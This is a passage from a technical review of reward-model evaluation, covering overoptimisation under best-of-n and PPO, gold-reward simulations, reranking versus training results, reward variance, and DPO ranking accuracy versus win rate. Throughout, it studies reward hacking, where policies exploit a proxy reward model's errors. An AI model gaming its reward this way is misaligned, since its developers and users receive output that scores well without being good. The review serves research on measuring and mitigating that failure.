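Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons instead, extra responses still helped for best-of-n and made no significant difference for PPO.

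How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the prompts. For best-of-n, accuracy on coding prompts was the best predictor of results on coding prompts, and the same held for mathematics. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was only 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others.

### Why equal accuracy allows unequal overoptimisation

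If a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy a determines the share of the proxy gain that is real. Wen and colleagues worked out this relation numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

$$\text{real share} = \cos^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (1 - a)\big)$$

An accuracy of 75% gives 50%, as in the earlier normal example, while 80% gives 65% and 90% gives 90%. Under this assumption, the gold score never falls as the proxy score rises, so overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense can't occur.

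Wen and colleagues' results did not follow the curve. When the gold reward was the model trained on unflipped labels, best-of-n caused almost no decline in the gold score. When it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score declined under nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

Accuracy measures how many pairs a proxy misorders, but not where the errors fall. Suppose a proxy ranks everything perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to a worthless 1% of responses. It misorders only the 2% of random pairs that contain one worthless response and one ordinary one, so its accuracy is 98%. But best-of-256 will return a worthless response 92% of the time. A proxy with the same accuracy and normal noise would keep 99.6% of its gain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a related result from an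 exact calculation over a small set of outputs, in which the location of a scoring defect changes which responses each optimisation method favours.

Gao and colleagues found some evidence for the opposite view, though they call it weak. In their experiments, reward models with equal validation loss tended to be about equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling, regardless of size or amount of training data. The models all came from one family and learned from noise-free labels, so they may have made errors on similar responses.

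### Reducing overoptimisation in best-of-n

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the gold-reward design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five proxies and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. For best-of-n, both rules eliminated overoptimisation at every n they tested, up to 12,500. For PPO, the rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small divergence penalty. Eliminating overoptimisation on a stored pool therefore didn't guarantee eliminating it in training. Ensembles also don't always help in training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, taking the lower score of two proxies from different families cut the trained model's win rate over the original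 from 67% to 61%, according to outside judges.

The later paper *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single proxy and limits how strongly selection relies on it. It uses soft best-of-n, which returns a response with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the response's proxy score. The choice is uniformly random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses responses with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which further optimisation stops helping.

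A synthetic test of soft best-of-n used 60,000 generated responses to one prompt. The proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of scores, where higher proxy scores meant lower true quality. From about n = 50, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A second test used the pool from Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 stored responses to each prompt and proxies trained on gold labels. Where overoptimisation occurred, the tuned version reached the peak gold score and avoided the decline. Tuning requires true scores, so a developer still needs some trustworthy grades.

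HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but the claim is false for some of them. For example, suppose responses are good if their proxy score is in the bottom half or between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and bad otherwise. A single sample is good 51% of the time, best-of-10 about 10%, best-of-1,000 about 90%, and best-of-100,000 almost never, so the average falls, rises and falls again. The claim does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as it did in the synthetic test. Otherwise, a search for the turning point could settle on the wrong n.

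Yu and colleagues try to detect unreliable scores without any true grades. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and the network's errors tend to be larger on unusual ones. Subtracting a multiple of this error from the reward makes best-of-n less likely to choose a response that the reward model may be misjudging. They trained the network only on responses to GSM8K problems, then tested the method on the program-checked answers described earlier.

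| Accuracy at n = 512 | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked best. The gains may come partly from format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty favoured a response that gave its answer in the required form over one that didn't. Such gains would be useful in practice, but they are weaker evidence that the method can recognise bad reasoning.

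### What if the gold model resembles its proxies?

The main objection to the gold-reward design is that the gold model is itself a reward model, often with the same architecture as the proxies trained on its labels. The gold model and the proxies may therefore share errors, which leaves the experiment open to evaluator leakage. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings, and that the design omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

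Shared errors make the loss look smaller than it is. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, if the evaluator's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the selector's, 75% of the selector's gain would appear real, when only 50% is. The gold score may also peak at a larger n than human approval would, so an n chosen from the simulation could be too large.

Wen and colleagues' main experiment is especially hard to generalize from, because its ten models share a base model and training data and differ mainly in randomly flipped labels. People's disagreements with a reward model are unlikely to be so random. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the reward models on different amounts of data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well than it did for reward models built on different base models. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data may have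 been too similar in accuracy to tell apart. Either way, 0.66 is not a general estimate of how well accuracy predicts best-of-n results.

Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Each proxy's correlations with the two gold models differed by at most 0.03, so sharing an architecture with a gold model made little difference in itself. But the gold models belong to the same series and had a correlation of 0.925 with each other, and every proxy learned from their combined labels. Judges from two other families agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 87% of the pairs they decided, so the gold reward is unlikely to be merely a quirk of one family, although no people graded the responses.

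Resemblance to the gold model can also change which method appears to win. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The judges and the gold model were all Qwen3 models, and the gold model was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate on stored pairs at every size, but in seven of eight settings the direct-answer judges trained policies that reached a higher peak gold rating. This looks like strong evidence against choosing a judge by its accuracy.

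However, the gold model also answers directly, so it may share preferences with the direct-answer judges. When Raychev and colleagues gave a sample of the stories to a different judge, it preferred the direct-answer stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct-answer policy at its highest gold rating began with the same line. The gold model was trained on stories by many different people, so its ratings may not be meaningful for such repetitive text.

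Yu and colleagues found overoptimisation with answers that a program can check, so its existence doesn't depend on a gold model. The size of the loss and the n at which it starts are less certain, because both depend on how closely the gold model's errors match the proxy's.

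## Whether reranking results predict models trained with the same reward

The simulations used a reward model as the ground truth. Malik and colleagues instead used ordinary tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following to score both reranked responses and trained models. They found that the reward models that are best at reranking can produce some of the worst models when used for training.

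### Good rerankers that trained worse models

For the reranking test, 113 reward models chose among the same 16 stored responses to each prompt. All the responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average test score of the responses they picked.

Using a weak generator helped. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger generators, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that it hardly mattered which one the reward model picked. With these generators, reward models that did well on one test no longer tended to do well on the others.

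For the training test, they ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from the same Tulu model. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The PPO results depended heavily on how the reward model had been made:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
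| The same, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with only Skywork preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

In the first group, policies trained with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5 were all about as good as the DPO version. The three Llama-based reward models were the best rerankers of the 17, but every policy trained with them scored at least three points lower than every policy from the first group. The policy trained with the best reranker scored 54.5, barely above the starting model. A reward model with the third-lowest best-of-16 score (48.0) yielded a policy that scored 60.2.

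Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to two kinds of mismatch. One is in lineage, the line of models from which a reward model descends. Two reward models built on Tulu with the Tulu data led to PPO scores of 59.5 and 60.3, while one built on Llama Instruct with the same data, learning rate and number of passes led to 56.4. This gap is surprisingly large, since Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same Llama base model. Loosening the penalty on divergence from the starting model didn't close it.

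The other mismatch is between the prompts used to train the reward model and the Tulu prompts used in PPO. With the same base model and training settings, the PPO-trained model scored 58.5 when the reward model was trained only on the Skywork data and 60.4 when it was trained on both datasets. The datasets also differ in their responses and labels, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

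Another finding from the same study suggests how lineage could matter more in training than in reranking. On 977 prompts, reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. Scoring Llama-like text higher has little effect on reranking when Tulu wrote all 16 candidates, but PPO can move the policy towards such text. Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

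The split also appears on other benchmarks. The three Llama-based reward models took the top three places on the original RewardBench, on RM-Bench and on the correctness part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark.

### How one bad reward model creates a high correlation

The published scores for the 17 reward models also allow a direct comparison of reranking with training. The correlations are:

| Reward models included | Benchmark and best-of-16 | Benchmark and PPO | Best-of-16 and PPO |
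|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| All except the worst | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| The 14 with unflipped labels | 0.65 | −0.72 | −0.54 |
| The 9 that also match the policy | 0.71 | −0.26 | −0.11 |

Across all 17 reward models, reranking results appear to predict very well how the trained policies perform. Nearly all of this relationship comes from one reward model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, picked very poor responses in reranking and produced a very poor policy in training. Without the three flipped-label models, which no developer would knowingly use, the reward models that did better at reranking tended to produce worse policies. The link between benchmark scores and reranking results weakens with a narrower selection of reward models but remains fairly strong.

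A developer could therefore have used a reranking test to detect a broken reward model here. The test would not have helped in choosing among the nine good ones, and it would have been misleading in choosing among the 14.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

Even when lineage and prompts match, reranking and training use the reward model's scores differently. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response in the sample. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also depend on how far apart the scores are.

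Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy itself writes:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, training has little to tell it which ones to write more often.

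Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them between 0 and 1. (These numbers are invented.)

| Response | Policy | True quality | Accurate reward model | Flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Muddled | 49% | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The accurate model orders all three pairs correctly, while the flawed model scores nonsense above the muddled response. With best-of-4, the average quality is 0.969 for the accurate model and 0.966 for the flawed one, because both pick the clear response whenever the sample contains one.

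For training, take the simplest policy, in which each response has its own adjustable logit, the number that determines its probability. With exact gradients and no divergence penalty, the logit of response y changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The accurate model gives an average reward of 0.980, so the clear response's logit rises at a rate of 0.50 × 0.020 = 0.010. The flawed model gives an average of 0.505, and the rate is 0.50 × 0.495 = 0.248. It also pushes the muddled response down, which the accurate model hardly does. Putting these changes together, true quality initially rises about 45 times as fast with the flawed model. The reward variances are 0.25 for the flawed model and 0.01 for the accurate one.

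Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models that generate one token at a time. The time needed to raise any expected reward by a fixed amount, including the true one, is at least of order

$$\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is the average over training prompts for the initial policy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. For simple policies like the one in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Which of two reward models works better can also depend on the initial policy, so no benchmark that ignores the policy can always rank them correctly.

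The developer could speed up training in the example by multiplying the scores by a constant or raising the learning rate, although multiplying the scores would also enlarge the penalty for nonsense. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, automatically rescales rewards. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. In the example, 92% of groups of eight would contain no nonsense, and in those groups GRPO would remove the accurate model's disadvantage almost completely. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory extend to GRPO, but low variance is probably less of a disadvantage with GRPO than the example suggests.

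Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a policy-gradient method called RLOO. The gold reward came from a reward model called ArmoRM. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth proxy by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. After they put all the rewards on a common scale, the variance was 0.111 for the sixth proxy and 0.314 to 0.630 for the others.

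The sixth reward model was 100% accurate, but training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations shouldn't be generalized, because there were only six reward models and one was designed to be accurate but produce slow gains.

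Accuracy became more important as training continued. In the first couple of passes, training on some proxies raised the gold reward more than training on it directly, but these gains levelled off sooner and the gold reward could then fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest increase in a model's own score. But it was inaccurate, and training on it didn't produce the largest gains in gold reward.

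Either low reward variance or overoptimisation might explain the poor PPO results of Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models, since both can leave a policy's test scores close to where they started. Measuring the variance on Tulu's responses and tracking the proxy score during training would help to distinguish them. If the proxy score hardly moved, the reward model scored responses too similarly. If the proxy score rose but the test scores did not, the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors.

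### Errors that hurt reranking but help training

Accuracy also counts every misordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on policy-gradient training. The last column gives their effects on best-of-n, which follow from its selection rule.

| Error | Effect on training | Effect on best-of-n |
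|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful, because the policy can learn to write it | Harmful when the sample contains it |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy can stall on it | Harmful only when it outscores everything better in the sample |
| A response gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually benign, unless it is one of the best responses | Usually small for large n |
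| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | Harmful at large n if the score is too high |
| A common mediocre response scores too low | Can be beneficial | Harmful when the sample contains nothing better |

The beneficial case is the least intuitive. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the remaining responses have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. Under the update rule above, the mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, compared with 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best response. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response. Once it produces little else, the gradient almost vanishes, which delays the shift to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response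 is rare enough at the start.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, that response's logit falls slightly and the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.020, so training moves directly towards the best response. But the same error lowers the average true reward of best-of-16 from 0.82 to −0.24, because 85% of samples of 16 then contain no response that the reward model scores highly.

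Rare errors can instead harm reranking more than training. In the earlier example, an overrated 1% of responses ruined best-of-256. In training, the policy seldom samples such a response at first. Shang and colleagues prove that a rare enough response has negligible influence even with exact gradients, which take every response into account. But the response must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so the result offers little reassurance about long runs.

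These proofs concern a single prompt and a much simplified policy, but Shang and colleagues found a similar stall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier for the initial model and each earned half the reward, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints could lead it to learn both. In other cases partial rewards worked as well or better, so which reward to use depends on the task and the model.

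They also used the classification to define a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It does not count a misordered pair as an error if the reward model scores the worse response below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to promote that response. They compared it with ordinary accuracy using 13 reward models and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with three training runs for each combination. ArmoRM again supplied the gold reward and was not among the 13.

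Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better, but no version of accuracy reached a rank correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The pattern was similar with accuracy measured on RewardBench 2 and with a GPT judge comparing the trained models' responses. These results are credible because the 13 reward models covered a wide range of benchmark scores and averaging over three runs reduced chance variation.

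### Studies that report better agreement

*Personalized RewardBench*, the benchmark for individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised test sets. The comparison used six reward models, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy.

This is weak evidence that the benchmark predicts either outcome. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The study's confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy are narrow, based on roughly 1,000 pairs, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from having only six reward models. The least accurate of the six came second in both best-of-16 and PPO.

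The evaluator, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was separate from all six selectors. It wasn't independent of the benchmark, because it graded responses with the same user-specific criteria that determined the preferred response in each benchmark pair. It agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of those pairs, but they were easy cases, since one response was written to meet the criteria and the other to avoid them.

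The six reward models ranked almost identically under best-of-16 and PPO, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Agreement this close would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. None of the reward models shared the policy's lineage, so the study did not include the contrast between related and unrelated reward models that disrupted the rankings in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

Despite this close agreement, a developer could still have had a bad training run. The untrained policy averaged 0.14 on the judge's scale, and best-of-16 raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23 with every reward model. After PPO, the policies trained with the two best reward models scored 0.33, but those trained with two others scored 0.09 and 0.08, lower than the untrained policy. Training used no divergence penalty, which makes such failures more likely.

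Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable training result in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, tests whether reward models recognise culturally appropriate responses in ten languages. They used 20 reward models for best-of-16 reranking and 17 for GRPO training, with the same Tulu starting model as Malik and colleagues. CARB scores correlated strongly with the best-of-16 results. After GRPO, CARB scores accounted for over 60% of the variance in the trained models' scores, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translated general benchmark, accounted for under 10%.

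GPT-4o graded the open-ended responses. It had also written questions, translated prompts and helped check labels for CARB, and it appears on CARB's leaderboard as a reward model, so the evaluation is not fully independent. But one of the three outcome tests scored final answers for accuracy, and the relation held there too, so a shared bias toward GPT-4o's style is unlikely to explain the whole result.

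The relation in Zhang and colleagues' study could depend on a few bad reward models, which is harder to rule out. In Malik and colleagues' data, the benchmark accounts for 51% of the variance in PPO results across all 17 reward models, but only 4% after the worst one is removed. If Zhang and colleagues' relation holds after a similar removal, it would be good evidence that a benchmark can predict training results when its content closely matches the task. GRPO's rescaling of rewards may also have helped the benchmark predict those results, by making differences in reward variance less important.

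Reranking results may not predict training results well, even if a benchmark predicts both. If the benchmark's correlation with each is 0.8, the correlation between them could be as low as 0.28.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, tested only reranking. They picked the best of five responses using reward models that output a numerical score, of which their leaderboard includes eight. Rankings on their benchmark generally correlated positively with the quality of the picks on three outside tests, while rankings on the original RewardBench predicted it poorly. Benchmark questions that required finding one good response among several also predicted the results better than questions with pairs, which makes sense because reranking is the same task.

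GPT-4-turbo labelled the benchmark but was not one of the selectors. Of the outside tests, MixEval is more independent than the others because it uses reference answers. Arena-Hard normally uses a GPT-4 model as judge, so it may favour the same kinds of responses as GPT-4-turbo. Zhou and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning because they considered it slow and unstable, so their correlations are not evidence about training.

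### How much 17 training runs can establish

Malik and colleagues' reranking result is a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91. With 17 training runs and a correlation of 0.5, the interval is 0.03 to 0.79. With six runs, a rank correlation has to reach 0.83 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These intervals are too narrow, because they treat the reward models as independent when many share a base model or training data.

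Training results also vary by chance. The two Tulu-based reward models with identical listed settings led to PPO scores 0.8 points apart, while the scores for all nine good reward models spanned only 1.2 points. One pair gives a very rough estimate of the noise, but it suggests that the order of the nine may be mostly due to chance. Noise this large would keep the correlation low even if better reward models trained slightly better policies.

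The narrow range has a similar effect. A correlation compares the trend with the scatter around it, so removing the extremes lowers the correlation even if the trend is unchanged. The slope is a better guide because restricting the range of benchmark scores doesn't systematically change it. Across the 12 reward models that matched the policy, including those with flipped labels, PPO scores rose by about 0.3 points for each benchmark point. If that trend continued among the nine good ones, the best should have beaten the worst by 5.5 points. Instead the fitted line slopes slightly downwards, and the top of the slope's 95% confidence interval corresponds to a gain of only about 0.7 points across the range.

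So the narrow range could be hiding a small benefit from higher benchmark scores, but not a large one, at least for this policy and training method. Part of the levelling-off may arise because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model. If a reward model improves the policy at first and then makes it worse, the reported result reflects only the policy's best point. This makes good and mediocre reward models look more alike than they would to a developer who couldn't check every stage of training against a trusted test.

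Accuracy helped predict PPO results in Wen and colleagues' simulations, but their reward models differed mainly in flipped labels. Public reward models also differ in lineage, training prompts and the spread of their scores, and each can affect training without lowering a reranking score. I would therefore use reranking to discard poor reward models, then briefly train the actual policy with each remaining one, preferably with more than one random seed.

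## The same model scoring fixed responses and writing its own

In the reranking and training experiments, a reward model scored responses and a separate policy wrote them. A tuned language model can do both. A researcher can check which of two stored responses the model assigns a higher probability to, then have it answer the prompts itself.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO training

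Chen and colleagues found that well-known preference-tuned models ranked stored pairs of responses poorly. On one validation set, four models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Averaging the log-probability over tokens raised this to 53% or 54%. If training had reached the exact optimum of its objective, the figure without averaging would typically have been above 90%.

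DPO usually stops far short of that optimum. The loss on a pair starts at log 2, or 0.69. If the reference model makes the worse response e^c times as probable as the better one, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is no higher than

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

When β is 0.1 and both responses are 200 tokens long, c is 10 if the reference model gives the worse response a log-probability that is higher by an average of 0.05 per token, and the loss must fall to 0.31. If the difference is 0.25 per token, c is 50 and the loss must fall to 0.007. Training can instead lower the average loss by widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When its validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs.

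They then had GPT-4 judge 500 of this model's own responses at various points during one pass of DPO training. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling too, so a developer who watched only stored pairs would have missed the decline. The same pattern appeared when they varied how strongly the loss depended on the reference model. The two measures agreed only for models that stayed close to the reference model.

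This result is from 2024, and the comparison with win rate used one small model and one dataset. It also measured distance in the model's weights, and that measure gives no threshold developers could apply to a different model.

### Offline and online training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training using the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO. Offline training used a fixed set of labelled pairs. In online training, the current policy wrote both responses at each step, and a preference model trained on those same labelled pairs picked the winner. The policies had 770 million parameters. A gold model with 11 billion parameters supplied the original labels and judged the results.

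On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally did better at the same divergence from the starting model. Yet the offline-trained policies were the better classifiers. Their accuracy on stored pairs rose to between 60% and 70%, while the online-trained policies stayed just below 50%. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy had little relation to win rate. (In the terms used earlier, Tang and colleagues measured reward accuracy, while Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy.)

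An accuracy below 50% is plausible because online training keeps replacing its pairs with new ones from the current policy. Once that policy writes better responses than either of the stored ones, nothing in the training makes it rank those two correctly.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap in win rate. In one experiment, they saved every pair that an online run had generated, then trained a new policy offline on the same pairs in random order. The new policy saw the same range of responses but still did worse than the online one, except perhaps on the Chatbot Arena data. Training offline on pairs written by the finished online policy didn't help either, although those responses were much better. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. The responses' similarity to what the model currently writes therefore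 seems to matter more than their quality.

The preference model that guided online training had the same architecture as the gold model, which might have inflated the online advantage. A later experiment used an outside judge. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for both methods. GPT-4o compared the summaries with human-written ones, and each figure averages three runs:

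| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

These results replicate the advantage of online training in written text with a different loss, model family and judge. They don't test whether online training also makes a policy worse at classifying pairs, and the models are again very small by current standards.

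The same study proves that offline and online training should reach the same solution if optimisation is perfect and the reward models can represent exactly the same preferences as the policies. It attributes the gap to judging a summary being simpler than writing one, which lets a reward model learn more from limited data than a policy does. If so, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and it nearly did in two such tests. With summaries of only two words, offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%. When the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online training did not improve it (0.352 compared with 0.354).

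Another explanation for the two-word result could be that there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so training on pairs can have fewer side effects on text outside the pairs.

### How probability moves to unseen text

A loss on pairs depends only on how the probability of one response changes relative to the other. Both can fall, as long as the rejected one falls further. Take a prompt that asks how to treat a minor burn, with two stored responses and two policies that training might produce. (The numbers are invented.)

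| Response | Before training | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold it under cool running water." (preferred) | 30% | 60% | 6% |
| "Put butter on it." (rejected) | 40% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Everything else | 30% | 32% | 93.2% |

Policy A doubled the probability of the preferred response and divided that of the rejected one by 5. Policy B divided the preferred response's probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 50. Both policies rank the pair correctly, and both raised the ratio of preferred to rejected probability by a factor of 10, so with β = 0.1 each has a DPO loss of 0.585.

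Suppose the preferred response is graded 1, the rejected one 0, and everything else averages 0.5 before training. The original model's value is then 0.45. Policy A's value is 0.76 if the average for everything else stays at 0.5. Policy B's value is 0.06 + 0.932g, where g is the average grade of the text that now makes up most of its output, so it beats the original model only if g is above 0.42. As with the restricted pair discussed earlier, the stored responses contain no information about g.

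If each response had its own adjustable logit, DPO could not produce policy B. A small step would raise the preferred response's logit by some amount ε and lower the other's by ε, which changes the log-probability of the preferred response by

$$\varepsilon\,(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l))$$

This is never negative. But a language model uses the same weights for all responses, so an update that makes one response less probable can also make similar ones less probable, including the preferred one.

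Tang and colleagues found that the average log-probability of the preferred stored responses fell in every experiment, and fell furthest in offline training. They note that the decline was milder in other researchers' experiments. A fall isn't harmful if the probability moves to better text. If it moves to poor text during online training, the policy will soon generate some of that text, the preference model will give it a low score, and the next update will make it less likely. Offline training never samples that text, so the labelled pairs can't correct it.

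The distinction is less sharp in practice. Tang and colleagues point out that a developer who repeatedly collects new pairs from the latest model and trains on them with an offline method is effectively training online.

### The argument that only win rate counts

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), who also co-wrote Chen and colleagues' study, argue in *Preference learning made easy* that ranking accuracy is the wrong measure in principle. They set two conditions for any score that relies only on preference data.

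One condition covers the simplest case, in which a model always gives one response to a single prompt and a competitor always gives another. The score must then rise with the share of people who prefer the model's response. The other condition is that the score must weight prompts, the model's responses and the competitor's responses by how often each occurs. Zhang and Ranganath prove that only one family of scores meets both:

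$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π₀ is the competitor and h is any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy isn't in the family, because it gives a stored pair of responses the same weight however often the model writes them, even if it never does.

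The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows mostly from the weighting condition, which requires the score to be an average over what the model writes. This rules out ranking accuracy almost by definition. It also rules out scores that many people would want, such as the quality of a model's worst answers.

The result also does not show which of two models is better, because the choice of h can reverse their order. Suppose one model wins 60% of comparisons on every prompt, while another wins 99% on half the prompts and 15% on the rest. The first has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57%. If h is the log-odds, the second scores higher, 1.43 to 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, using the log-odds is the same as comparing average rewards.

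The argument is strongest against treating ranking accuracy as the goal. It leaves open whether a low-compute test on stored responses can predict the win rate. Replaying best-of-n from a suitable pool estimates a win rate directly. Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. They recommend choosing among saved versions of the model by win rate, which would have detected the decline that Chen and colleagues saw.

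### Why a likelihood score depends on wording

A tuned model's probabilities have a weakness even when used only to judge stored responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two scorers built from the same language model and preference pairs. The explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit one uses β log(π/π_ref), the quantity behind reward accuracy.

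The explicit and implicit models were both trained to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four hand-written responses of each kind. Both models were perfectly accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time.

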